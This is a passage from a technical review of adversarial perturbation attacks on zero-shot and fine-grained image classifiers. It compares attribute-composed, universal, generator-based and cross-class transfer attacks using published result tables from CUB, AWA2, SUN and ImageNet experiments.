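$$e_c = \sum_{a=1}^{A}\omega_a^c\,u_a, \qquad \omega_a^c = \tanh\big(v_a^{\top} W_a z^c\big)$$

Here $z^c$ is the class description, $v_a$ is a word vector for the attribute's name, and $W_a$ is a learned matrix. The weights lie between −1 and 1, so the attack can add or subtract each attribute's pattern. For an unseen species, the attacker inserts its description into the same formula. This supplies what the method of Gupta and colleagues lacks for such a species.

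Training uses images from seen classes only and minimises the sum of three terms. The main one is a ranking loss:

$$\max\big\{0,\ \delta + s_y(I+e_y) - \max_{c\neq y}s_c(I+e_y)\big\}$$

The first term reaches zero once some wrong class outscores the true class $y$ by the margin $\delta$, which Shafiee and Elhamifar set to 8. The second term limits the size of each attribute's pattern. The third, the utility loss, is meant to keep every attribute in use. For each attribute, it adds up the absolute weights over all classes and squares the total, then sums these squares over the attributes.

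As printed, the utility loss is smallest when all the weights are zero, so it cannot by itself keep attributes in use. But it penalises a few large totals more than many small ones, which may be how it spreads the weights. On CUB, an attack trained with the ranking loss alone fooled one recogniser on 24% of seen-class images and 18% of unseen-class images. Adding the utility loss raised these rates to 90% and 82%, and using all three loss terms raised them to 96% and 89%.

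Shafiee and Elhamifar tested the attack on birds (CUB, 150 seen and 50 unseen species), animals (AWA2, 40 and 10) and scenes (SUN, 645 and 72). They compared it with the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and with a generator that, unlike those described earlier, outputs one fixed pattern. Both baselines were also trained on seen classes.

Of the four victim models, DAZLE looks for each attribute separately, while DCN and CNZSL compare a single feature vector with the class descriptions. CEZSL generates feature vectors for the unseen classes and trains an ordinary classifier on them. For images the model originally classified correctly, the table gives the percentage that each attack made it misclassify, with seen classes before the slash and unseen classes after it. Every pattern has a Euclidean length of 6.

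| Dataset | Victim | Universal | Generator | Attribute-composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | DAZLE | 35 / 24 | 27 / 19 | 96 / 89 |
| CUB | DCN | 51 / 46 | 21 / 21 | 70 / 70 |
| CUB | CNZSL | 26 / 25 | 18 / 21 | 96 / 91 |
| CUB | CEZSL | 39 / 40 | 35 / 35 | 99 / 95 |
| AWA2 | DAZLE | 9 / 15 | 11 / 16 | 89 / 76 |
| AWA2 | DCN | 2 / 5 | 7 / 10 | 8 / 15 |
| AWA2 | CNZSL | 13 / 12 | 9 / 12 | 54 / 42 |
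| AWA2 | CEZSL | 24 / 21 | 12 / 15 | 81 / 75 |
| SUN | DAZLE | 41 / 22 | 46 / 27 | 75 / 55 |
| SUN | DCN | 41 / 21 | 30 / 15 | 59 / 33 |
| SUN | CNZSL | 29 / 16 | 27 / 20 | 22 / 12 |
| SUN | CEZSL | 29 / 28 | 26 / 26 | 92 / 89 |

The attribute-composed attack is the strongest in every row except CNZSL on SUN. On birds, the simple universal pattern is almost as effective on unseen species as on seen ones against three of the four victim models, but it fools few images in either group. Composing patterns from attributes therefore helps mainly by making the attack specific to a class, which improves it on both seen and unseen birds.

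The ranking of the attacks changes when the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel. With a limit of 0.06, the generator beats the attribute-composed attack in four of twelve cases, three of them on the scene dataset SUN. For DAZLE on SUN, the generator fools 90% of seen-class and 78% of unseen-class images, compared with 85% and 71% for the attribute-composed attack. The gap is much larger for CNZSL on SUN, at 75% and 55% compared with 48% and 19%. The one case outside SUN is DCN on birds, at 74% and 73% compared with 70% and 66%.

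Shafiee and Elhamifar attribute the losses on SUN to abstract attributes, such as "research" or "vacation", which correspond to no particular colour or shape. SUN also has only 16 training images per class. The measure of perturbation size probably contributes too. If the images are 224 pixels square, a pattern that changes every colour value by 0.06 has a Euclidean length of about 23, almost four times the 6 allowed in the first test. This favours a generator whose output is close to the limit everywhere over a pattern that has a few high peaks and is weak elsewhere.

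Another result casts some doubt on the need for class descriptions. Shafiee and Elhamifar report in *Supplementary Materials* that, on AWA2 under the largest-change limit, equal attribute weights worked better than learned ones. Equal weights make the sum identical for every class, so this version is a single universal pattern. Under the other limit, equal weights were worse on all three datasets.

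The attack also pushes images towards a small set of wrong classes. On CUB, perturbed images of seen species were assigned to 33 of the 200 classes, and those of unseen species to 44. Grey catbirds, Arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants were often mistaken for painted buntings, whose red breast is unusual among the species in the dataset.

An attacker may not be able to meet the method's requirements in retrieval. The attacker needs a description of the query's species, and must either know the species or read it from the victim model's prediction. A retrieval system returns images and does not predict a species. Shafiee and Elhamifar tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether their patterns would also lower the rank of true matches.

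### When predictions shift towards unseen classes

*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that unseen classes are harder to attack with per-image perturbations. The attack on zero-shot classifiers raised the loss for the true class over several steps, using descriptions in place of the missing weights of unseen classes. On CUB, five steps cut the accuracy of ReZSL, a ResNet-based classifier, from 73.8% to zero on seen species, but only from 71.9% to 24.2% on unseen ones.

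This result comes from how these classifiers choose between seen and unseen classes. Training on seen classes makes their scores too high, so at test time the system subtracts a fixed penalty $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class, but the attack does not account for this penalty.

Suppose the penalty is 0.20. After the attack, an unseen bird scores 0.50 for its own species, 0.40 for another unseen species and 0.65 for a seen one. The attack has met its objective, since a wrong class has the highest raw score. But the penalty lowers the seen species' score to 0.45, so the correct species wins. A seen bird, meanwhile, scores 0.50 for its own species, 0.65 for another seen species and 0.48 for an unseen one. The penalty lowers the first two scores to 0.30 and 0.45, so the unseen species wins. The classifier now favours unseen labels for both birds, which makes it right about the unseen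 bird and wrong about the seen one.

Peng and colleagues tested this by choosing a new penalty after the attack. They also designed an attack that raises the seen classes' average score relative to the unseen classes' average, without using the image's label. Both attacks took five steps. The table gives percent accuracy on CUB, again with seen classes first.

| Classifier | Clean | Attack on the true class | Same attack, new penalty | Attack on the balance, new penalty |
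|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReZSL | 73.8 / 71.9 | 0.0 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 17.4 | 8.9 / 8.5 |
| PSVMA | 75.2 / 72.8 | 0.1 / 27.4 | 21.4 / 19.1 | 3.0 / 4.1 |
| ZeroMamba | 66.0 / 64.3 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 9.1 / 3.1 | 2.4 / 4.4 |

For ReZSL and PSVMA, the new penalty almost removes the difference between seen and unseen species. On AWA2, it changes ReZSL's accuracy from 0.0% to 35.9% on seen animals and from 37.5% to 31.5% on unseen ones. ZeroMamba was already rarely correct on unseen classes before the new penalty, so there was little unseen accuracy to explain.

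Another result supports this conclusion. Unseen images were easy to attack when the classifier's choices and the loss the attack raised were both limited to unseen classes. Five attack steps then cut accuracy to 0.1% or less for all three classifiers on all three datasets.

A new penalty restores some accuracy, so Peng and colleagues call the original attack's success "spurious". That overstates the classifiers' robustness, because even with the best penalty, ReZSL recognises 17% of the birds, down from more than 70%, and a defender would have to know about the attack to choose that penalty.

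Their attack on the balance between seen and unseen classes is also relevant to universal perturbations, because its target is the same for every image. That target is the difference between the average seen description and the average unseen one. Pushing many images in roughly the same direction in description space was enough to defeat the classifiers, although each image still needed its own pixel changes.

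A similar bias may affect the attribute attack's comparison on SUN. DAZLE's clean accuracy there was 24.3% on seen scenes and 52.3% on unseen ones, so its predictions may already have favoured unseen classes. That preference might explain why the attack fooled fewer images of unseen scenes. Retrieval by feature similarity has no class scores to rebalance, so a query from an unseen class would get no such protection.

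### Patterns applied to other datasets

Recent work has tested universal patterns on whole datasets whose images were not used to compute them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed patterns on ImageNet photographs for CLIP models. Their feature attack starts from a random pattern and adjusts it, within a budget of 12, to lower the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of clean and perturbed images. They tested the patterns on nine CLIP models not used in the computation. The table gives the percentage of clean classification accuracy that the attack removed.

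| Surrogate models available | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | SUN397 (scenes) | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 49.9 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 74.8 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 78.7 |
| 64 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 80.1 |

The pattern did about as much damage on Stanford Cars (called Cars-196 above) as on ImageNet, the source of its training images. Adding surrogate models more than doubled its effect on cars, while Huang and colleagues report that the choice of training images made little difference. In this setting, differences between models limited the attack much more than differences between datasets.

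As with ImageNet pretraining, however, the classes are "new" only in a weak sense, because CLIP learns from enormous collections of captioned web images, which must include many of these cars. The test also matched images with class names in text, rather than ranking photographs of one car model against those of another.

A test on medical images gave less uniform results. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted a pattern to microscope images of colorectal tissue, again by making the clean and perturbed feature vectors dissimilar. On new images from that dataset, the pattern reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 12.27% when the classifier used features from the attacked network, UNI2-h. With features from two other networks, accuracy fell from 96.42% to 48.69% and from 97.23% to 25.52%. On six tissue classes from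 another dataset, the same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20% across the networks tested.

The pattern evidently lost much of its effect on the second dataset. The new classes may be the cause, but the images also came from a different collection, whose slides may differ in staining and scanning. A fair test would use one collection and hold out some of its tissue classes.

An attacker can also fit a pattern too closely to the surrogate network. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that universal perturbations are especially prone to this, and they use both past and predicted future gradients to steady each update. The pathology experiments offer some support. When Wang and colleagues trained without random masking and without randomly dropping parts of the network's attention, the pattern became stronger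 against its own surrogate and weaker against other networks. A universal pattern may therefore fail on an unseen bird because it was fitted too closely to the surrogate, even if the species presents no special difficulty.

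## Perturbation generators trained on ImageNet and tested on birds, cars and aircraft

A perturbation generator, like a universal pattern, is trained using only the attacker's images and surrogate model, but it produces a separate perturbation for each image. In the experiments below, the attacker trains a generator on ImageNet photographs against an ImageNet classifier, then applies it unchanged to photographs of birds, cars and aircraft and tests the resulting images on classifiers trained on those subjects.

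Two such generators differ mainly in their training signal. The cross-domain attack (CDA), from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019), uses the surrogate's class scores. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses features from a middle layer. If class scores tie a perturbation to the seen classes, CDA should lose more of its strength than BIA on the new datasets.

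### Training and applying a generator

Both generators have the same architecture, which shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it again. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator turns a training image $x$ into an altered image $G(x)$.
2. Clipping $G(x)$ to the perturbation budget gives the perturbed image $x'$.
3. The surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, processes both $x$ and $x'$, and a loss compares its outputs.
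4. The gradient of the loss changes the generator's weights.

Only the first two steps run at test time, so the surrogate's class-prediction weights can affect the perturbation only through what the generator learned from them.

### The two losses

Let $a_k$ be the surrogate's score for class $k$ on the clean image and $a'_k$ its score on the perturbed one. CDA trains the generator to maximise a "relativistic" cross-entropy,

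$$J_{CDA} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

where $y$ is the clean image's class. The loss grows when the score of class $y$ falls further than the other scores do.

Differentiating this loss with respect to the perturbed image's feature vector gives a push of the same form as before:

$$g = \sum_k r_k W_k - W_y, \qquad r_k = \frac{e^{a'_k-a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a'_j-a_j}}$$

While the scores are unchanged, every $r_k$ is $1/K$, so the push is from $W_y$ towards the average of all the rows. Ordinary cross-entropy weights the classes by their probabilities. If the surrogate gives class $y$ a probability of 99%, the steps towards all the other classes have a combined weight of 0.01. With the relativistic loss and 1,000 classes, that combined weight is 0.999.

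Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against a ResNet-152 and measured the share of predictions on ImageNet photographs that the perturbations changed. Using the relativistic loss raised that share from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121.

BIA ignores the classification head. If $F(x)$ is the output of a chosen middle layer, the generator learns to minimise the cosine similarity

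$$J_{BIA} = \frac{F(x')\cdot F(x)}{\lVert F(x')\rVert\,\lVert F(x)\rVert}$$

This resembles the feature attacks on retrieval, but it acts on an earlier layer than the feature vector $f$.

Zhang and colleagues (not the CD-UAP team) also proposed two optional modules, neither of which uses class scores. Random normalisation randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate datasets with different pixel statistics. Domain-agnostic attention averages across the layer's feature maps to find where in the image the layer responds most, and gives those places more weight in the loss.

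With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the best choice of layer was a middle one against the bird, car and aircraft classifiers and a deep one against other ImageNet classifiers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that features become more specific to one dataset in later layers. They included the fine-grained classifiers when comparing layers, which an attacker without access to those classifiers could not have done, so this tuning may have somewhat improved BIA's results.

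### Results on birds, cars and aircraft

Zhang and colleagues trained each generator for one pass through about 1.2 million ImageNet images. They tested both attacks, CDA and BIA, with a perturbation budget of 10 on the full test sets of CUB-200-2011, Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft. The victim models had three architectures, all trained with DCL, a method for fine-grained recognition. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly, with CDA before the slash and BIA after it.

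| Surrogate | Dataset | ResNet-50 | SENet-154 | SE-ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | CUB | 87.35 | 86.81 | 86.56 |
| No attack | Cars | 94.35 | 93.36 | 92.97 |
| No attack | Aircraft | 92.23 | 92.08 | 91.90 |
| VGG-16 | CUB | 69.69 / 32.74 | 62.51 / 52.99 | 71.00 / 58.04 |
| VGG-16 | Cars | 75.94 / 39.61 | 72.45 / 69.90 | 84.64 / 70.17 |
| VGG-16 | Aircraft | 71.53 / 28.92 | 58.33 / 60.31 | 63.39 / 46.92 |
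| VGG-19 | CUB | 59.48 / 48.90 | 61.08 / 52.33 | 68.50 / 56.47 |
| VGG-19 | Cars | 58.53 / 66.34 | 70.70 / 72.45 | 80.70 / 75.08 |
| VGG-19 | Aircraft | 59.26 / 50.95 | 52.24 / 54.04 | 62.26 / 51.79 |
| ResNet-152 | CUB | 45.15 / 43.55 | 53.69 / 49.50 | 52.86 / 55.54 |
| ResNet-152 | Cars | 57.72 / 31.65 | 63.09 / 54.12 | 73.05 / 67.21 |
| ResNet-152 | Aircraft | 64.87 / 38.49 | 46.74 / 32.46 | 59.11 / 51.19 |
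| DenseNet-169 | CUB | 52.92 / 21.79 | 60.96 / 29.29 | 57.04 / 39.13 |
| DenseNet-169 | Cars | 53.64 / 9.58 | 73.66 / 44.46 | 75.51 / 49.06 |
| DenseNet-169 | Aircraft | 62.23 / 8.04 | 61.42 / 27.84 | 59.83 / 33.87 |

BIA reduced accuracy more than CDA in 31 of the 36 comparisons. Three of the five exceptions came from the VGG-19 surrogate, with which BIA was slightly weaker than CDA on cars overall. Some exceptions are small enough to be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated BIA's training against VGG-16 five times, SENet-154's accuracy on aircraft under attack ranged from 57.37% to 62.02%, which includes the 58.33% under CDA. The largest exception, almost eight points on cars with the ResNet-50 victim, is harder to attribute to chance.

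The next table averages the nine victims, for which the mean clean accuracy was 90.85%.

| Surrogate | CDA | BIA | BIA with random normalisation | BIA with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.94 | 51.07 | 43.17 | 40.65 |
| VGG-19 | 63.64 | 58.71 | 47.78 | 42.68 |
| ResNet-152 | 57.36 | 47.08 | 38.67 | 41.60 |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.91 | 29.23 | 27.72 | 20.75 |

BIA's average lead over CDA ranged from 5 points with VGG-19 as the surrogate to 33 with DenseNet-169. For VGG-19, adding the attention module to BIA lowered accuracy by 16 points, about three times the gain from replacing CDA with plain BIA.

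The choice of surrogate also mattered more than the number of surrogates. Against SENet-154, a BIA generator trained on all four surrogates together reduced accuracy to 29.15% on birds, 46.47% on cars and 36.87% on aircraft. A generator trained on DenseNet-169 alone did about as well on birds and cars and clearly better on aircraft.

### Is CDA weaker because the classes are new?

CDA might be the weaker attack even on seen classes. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results allow a partial check, because one of the ImageNet victims was also a ResNet-50. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, that network kept 49% of its clean accuracy under CDA, while the ResNet-50 victims on the other datasets kept 80% on birds, 80% on cars and 78% on aircraft. Under BIA, the figures were 34% on ImageNet, 37% on birds, 42% on cars and 31% on aircraft. CDA therefore lost much more of its strength on the new datasets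 than BIA, which lost little.

The contrast is sharper with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. CDA and BIA were almost equally effective against the ImageNet ResNet-50, reducing its accuracy to 6.46% and 6.97% respectively. Against the fine-grained ResNet-50 victims, BIA led by 31 points on birds, 44 on cars and 54 on aircraft. The ImageNet network had so little accuracy left under both attacks that its results may hide some difference between them, but this does not apply to the VGG-16 comparison.

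An experiment in the other direction gave a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained both generators on 5,794 bird photographs from CUB against a bird classifier, so the bird species were seen classes and the cars and aircraft were unseen. The table gives the mean accuracy after the attack, in percent. For the fine-grained datasets, the victims were SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101.

| Tested on | CDA | BIA | BIA's lead |
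|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 64.34 | 40.40 | 23.94 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.37 | 68.25 | 6.12 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 71.17 | 57.90 | 13.27 |
| ImageNet | 50.99 | 44.15 | 6.84 |

BIA's lead was largest on the seen classes. Evidently, a class-score generator can be much weaker than a feature generator even when its surrogate covers every class. The bird photographs came from the CUB test set, so the generators had probably trained on the same images used to test them, and the training set was tiny compared with ImageNet. Even so, the result shows that the absence of the victim's classes is not the whole reason for CDA's weakness.

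Another possible reason is that CDA fits its surrogate too closely. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of its own surrogate, VGG-16, to 0.40%, compared with 1.55% for BIA, but it was weaker than BIA against five of the six other networks tested. An attack on the scores can exploit quirks of every layer of the surrogate, while an attack on a middle layer can exploit only quirks of the layers up to that one.

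The comparison with CDA also changes two things at once, because BIA drops class scores and uses an earlier layer. The layer results suggest that depth matters by itself, since a feature loss on a deep layer also transferred less well to the fine-grained datasets. Testing a loss on the final feature vector, just before the classification head, would separate the two changes better. If that loss transferred as poorly as CDA, most of BIA's advantage would come from the earlier layer.

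Attacks that optimise a perturbation for each image also provide evidence that dropping class scores is not enough for strong transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested dispersion reduction, which makes a middle layer's features more uniform without using class scores. It left a mean accuracy of 80.84% to 86.25%, depending on the surrogate, while projected gradient descent, an iterative attack that uses class scores, left 79.81% to 84.40%. CDA was much stronger than either, although it was trained on class scores. Self-supervised perturbation, another per-image feature attack, left 48.65% to 67.65%, so two attacks that don't use class scores can differ as much as CDA and BIA do.

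Naseer and colleagues ran a cleaner test of unseen classes within ImageNet. They split its 1,000 classes into two halves and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each. This avoids the overlap that pretraining creates between ImageNet and the bird or car classes, and it keeps the style of the photographs the same. Perturbations from the relativistic loss transferred to the unseen half significantly better than those from ordinary cross-entropy. Both losses use class scores, so transfer also depends on the form of the class-score loss. Adding a middle-layer loss to this experiment would make it a much better test of CDA against BIA than the move from ImageNet to birds.

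### Later generators

Most generators published since BIA have kept a feature loss and changed something else. *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) adds two components that use spatial frequency to separate an image into coarse, medium and fine detail. The first randomly alters the coarse and fine detail of the training images. The second is a loss that pushes apart the clean and perturbed features of the medium detail while keeping those of the coarse and fine detail together.

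With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the first component alone lowered mean accuracy under BIA from 51.07% to 46.24%, and the second alone lowered it to 45.36%. Using both lowered it to 44.05% (40.85% on birds, 51.23% on cars and 40.08% on aircraft). Using both also lowered the mean accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 24.86% to 19.66%, so the improvement is not specific to unseen classes. It also cannot come from dropping class scores, because BIA had already dropped them.

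In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined how such generators affect the surrogate. They found that LTP, a 2021 generator that maximises the squared distance between middle-layer features, left about 83% of the layer's 512 channels largely unaffected. LTP and BIA also added nearly the same circular pattern to every image, so their outputs are much closer to universal perturbations than their design suggests.

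NAT instead trains separate generators that each attack one channel. Nakka and Alahi briefly trained 512 generators, used a second ImageNet classifier to choose the 40 that transferred best, and trained those fully. The table compares the generators when VGG-16 is the surrogate and the attacker has one attempt per image. Where publications report different measurements, it gives both.

| Generator | Training signal | Mean accuracy left (%) |
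|---|---|---|
| GAP (2018) | Class scores, ordinary cross-entropy | 69.78 or 79.30 |
| CDA (2019) | Class scores, relativistic cross-entropy | 69.94 or 70.67 |
| LTP (2021) | Middle-layer features, squared distance | 49.91 or 50.06 |
| BIA (2022) | Middle-layer features, cosine similarity | 50.93 or 51.07 |
| BIA with attention (2022) | The same, weighted by location | 40.65 |
| FACL-Attack (2024) | Middle-layer features, split by frequency | 44.05 |
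| NAT (2025) | One channel of a middle layer | 40.94 |

The large improvement came between CDA and LTP, when the loss moved from class scores to a middle layer. Progress since then is less clear than the published comparisons suggest. Yang et al. and Nakka and Alahi both used plain BIA as their baseline, although BIA with the attention module had already reached 40.65% in 2022. The two published values for GAP differ by almost ten points, probably because Nakka and Alahi had to train it themselves, so small differences between publications mean little.

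In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) see a wider problem of this kind. They tested many transfer attacks on ImageNet under uniform settings and found that some did not outperform established baselines.

NAT's gains are much larger when the attacker can try several generators. If an attack counts as successful when any attempt works, mean accuracy falls to 17.97% with 10 generators and 12.38% with 40. Unlike the other attacks in the table, this requires the attacker to see which attempt succeeded.

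Two other generators from 2025 also changed parts of the method other than the use of class scores. *AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) keeps BIA's cosine loss and gives the generator a second image, from another class, as a guide. The paper describes the untargeted version as on par with existing methods. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the surrogate with two vision transformers trained on images without class labels. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

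Wu and colleagues also report a case in which class scores worked better than middle-layer features. They trained CDA and BIA against the same label-trained vision transformer and tested both on 12 ImageNet classifiers. CDA changed more predictions than BIA on all 12, averaging 75.6% compared with 26.1%. Wu and colleagues' own generator, trained without any class labels, averaged 79.5%. The advantage of middle-layer features over class scores therefore depends on the surrogate, at least for seen classes. BIA was designed for convolutional networks, and its loss may suit a transformer's layers less well.

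### What changes along with the classes

Moving from ImageNet to a fine-grained dataset changes the image size and the victims' training as well as the classes. The photographs are 448 pixels wide instead of the 224 used to train the generators, so a pattern of a given size in pixels covers a smaller part of the object. The victims are DCL networks, which normally start from ImageNet weights. If these did, their early layers still resemble those of an ImageNet classifier. That would help BIA more than CDA because BIA attacks early and middle layers.

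The type of image can affect transfer more than whether the classes are new. STL-10 contains small photographs of ten everyday categories, such as dogs and ships, most of which ImageNet covers in some form. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA lowered accuracy on STL-10 only from 77.59% to 69.45%, but it roughly halved accuracy on aircraft variants. The aircraft should have been harder to attack if new classes were the main obstacle.

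The fine-grained victim models are all classifiers trained on every class in their test sets, whereas in retrieval of unseen classes, the test classes would be new to both the generator and the victim. A perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel an image also does not necessarily make a retrieval search fail.

Testing the trained generators on retrieval would take little extra work. A researcher could apply the existing CDA and BIA generators to the 100 test species of the usual CUB retrieval split and measure the Recall@1 of a network trained on the other 100 species. Random noise with the same budget would provide a baseline, which the fine-grained comparisons above lack. At a budget of 10, Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise alone changed 17% to 24% of predictions on three ImageNet classifiers.

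## Attacks computed on a model with other classes, or with no classification head

The generators in the previous section were trained entirely on ImageNet before being applied to images of birds or cars. An attacker who has the query image can instead optimise a perturbation specifically for it, using a surrogate model whose classes don't include the query's. The surrogate may have a classification head for other classes, or it may be only the part of a network that computes features. Nearly all experiments on such attacks measure a classifier's errors rather than ranking quality.

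### Two halves of ImageNet

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) ran the most careful test of transfer between models with disjoint classes, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*. They built 30 super-classes, each from five ImageNet classes. "Small vehicle", for example, combines station wagons, convertibles, jeeps, pickups and sports cars. They split the super-classes into two sets of 15, A and B, then trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on set A as surrogates and six networks of other architectures on set B as victims.

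Their attacks are targeted: the victim should output a particular class from set B. The surrogates have no score for that class, so the attacker needs a stand-in from set A and finds it as follows:

1. Send clean photographs from set A to the victim and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Collect the answers in a table, the class correspondence matrix, with a count for each pair of classes.
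3. For the desired class in set B, look up a class in set A whose photographs often received that label.
4. On the surrogates, perturb the image towards the class from set A.

A victim model that has a class for snakes but not for lizards tends to label lizards as snakes, so an attacker who wants the output "snake" pushes the image towards "lizard". The matrices of these class pairs were similar across victim architectures, and a person would guess most of the strong pairs, so an attacker might be able to choose pairs without querying the victim model.

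Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of pushing, both with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The first is a class-score attack, a momentum-based version of the basic iterative method that raises the surrogates' score for the stand-in class. The second, the Feature Distribution Attack, works on several middle and late layers. For each layer $\ell$ and each stand-in class, the attacker first trains a small auxiliary model that estimates the probability $p_\ell$ that the layer's output $F_\ell$ came from an image of that class. The attack then maximises the average over the chosen layers of

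$$p_\ell\big(y_{proxy}\mid F_\ell(x')\big) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert F_\ell(x')-F_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert F_\ell(x)\rVert}$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the perturbed one and $y_{proxy}$ the stand-in class. The second term rewards any movement away from the clean features.

This attack still uses a class of the surrogate to guide the perturbation, so it is not a feature attack in the sense used so far. The weight $\eta$ was $10^{-6}$ for the ResNet-50 and $10^{-5}$ for the DenseNet-121, so the class term normally dominates. The comparison is mainly between reading the class at the output and reading it at an earlier layer.

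The table gives results for the eleven pairs that Inkawhich and colleagues tested in their first split. The number before each slash is the percentage of images the victims misclassified, and the number after it is the percentage they assigned to the desired class. Both are averages over the six victims, each attacked with about 3,300 images that it had classified correctly.

| Desired class (set B) | Stand-in (set A) | Class-score attack | Middle-layer attack |
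|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 |
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 27.6 / 13.8 | 75.4 / 69.2 |
| Snake | Lizard | 31.6 / 12.3 | 69.8 / 56.5 |
| Big cat | House cat | 29.8 / 11.3 | 74.1 / 54.1 |
| Beetle | Other insect | 29.6 / 8.1 | 68.0 / 32.0 |
| Crab | Turtle | 28.2 / 6.6 | 62.3 / 25.1 |
| Crab | Fish | 25.9 / 5.8 | 61.3 / 25.0 |
| Monkey | Weasel family | 25.0 / 4.5 | 63.4 / 13.7 |
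| Clothing | Musical instrument | 24.8 / 8.0 | 42.5 / 8.9 |
| Beetle | Spider | 24.5 / 2.5 | 45.9 / 5.7 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 |

The middle-layer attack reached a targeted success rate of about 25% or more for seven of the eleven pairs. It beat the class-score attack on every pair, and by a factor of ten when small vehicles stood in for large ones. Both attacks aim at the same substitute for the absent class, so the substitution alone can't explain why the class-score attack is weaker. The middle-layer attack may also have done better because Inkawhich and colleagues chose its layers by testing which ones transferred best between the two surrogates.

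A strong correspondence doesn't guarantee success. With boats as the stand-in for large vehicles, the victim models misclassified 59.9% of the images but labeled only 2.1% of the images as large vehicles. An even spread of errors over the 14 available classes would have given about 4.3%, so the perturbation caused errors without directing them toward large vehicles.

The attack's success also depends on the starting image. When lizards stood in for snakes, the middle-layer attack caused 84% of monkey images to be classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing images.

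### When the two sets share fewer concepts

In the first split, both sets contain dogs, cats and road vehicles of some kind. The second split is harder because all the dogs are in set A, and all the cats and road vehicles are in set B. The highest targeted success rates in this split were 44.8%, with trains standing in for large vehicles, and 44.4%, with insects standing in for spiders. The rate was 22.5% with spaniels standing in for house cats, and only 5.6% with fruit standing in for fungi.

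Averaged over the pairs in each split, the middle-layer attack's targeted success rate fell by about a third, from 32.5% to 21.1%, while its error rate fell only from 63.5% to 54.5%. The error rate is more relevant to an untargeted attack on a ranking.

The class-score attack had an average error rate of 27.1% in both splits, even though the splits differ in how much the two sets have in common. This suggests that the errors came from a general disturbance, and a budget of 16 allows a fairly large one. Inkawhich and colleagues did not test random noise, so some of the errors might have occurred without any attack on class scores.

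The case of unseen birds is closer to the first split than to the second, because every test species in CUB has relatives among the training species, and many have close ones. If the pattern also holds for bird retrieval, a related seen species should be usable in place of an unseen one.

In a larger test, Inkawhich and colleagues computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers and applied them to three classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They chose 20 pairs of classes, one from each dataset. In eight pairs the two classes are the same, such as "carousel" or "fountain", and in the other twelve they are only related, such as "campsite" in Places365 and "mountain tent" in ImageNet. The table averages the published results within each group, again with the error rate first.

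| Pairs | Class-score attack | Middle-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 shared classes | 58.2 / 3.1 | 88.8 / 43.7 |
| 12 related classes | 57.5 / 2.3 | 83.7 / 26.4 |

When the source model lacked the exact class, the middle-layer attack's targeted success fell by about two fifths, but its error rate fell by only five points. The pairs are few and differ in difficulty, but the result agrees with the two ImageNet splits, where a missing class also reduced targeted success much more than the error rate.

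If the attacker can query the victim further, the transferred perturbation is also a good starting point for a search. Inkawhich and colleagues refined it with a method that estimates the victim's gradient from its responses to slightly altered images. With monkeys used in place of the weasel family, 500 queries raised targeted success from 24% to 61%. The same search reached 31% when it started from the class-score perturbation and 12% without a transferred perturbation.

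### Attacking a feature extractor under an unknown head

Many systems combine a published network's feature extractor with a new classification head trained on their own classes. An attacker can download the same extractor but doesn't know the head. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) call attacks made without knowing the head "headless" in *Headless Horseman*. Retrieval is similar because it uses no classification head.

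Their first experiment tests how much the head matters when the attacker knows the victim's classes. They discarded the head of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced each class score with the distance from an image's feature vector to that class's mean. The attack moves the image away from its own class mean relative to the other means. On a ResNet-18 trained with a different random seed, it reduced accuracy to 10.57% at a budget of 8, compared with 11.01% for projected gradient descent through the head. At a budget of 4, the attack through the head was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 35.24% compared with 37.64%.

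Neural collapse would predict this near-equality, because under it the class means contain almost all the information an attacker could get from the head. An attacker who uses the means still needs classes, because computing a mean requires labelled photographs of the class.

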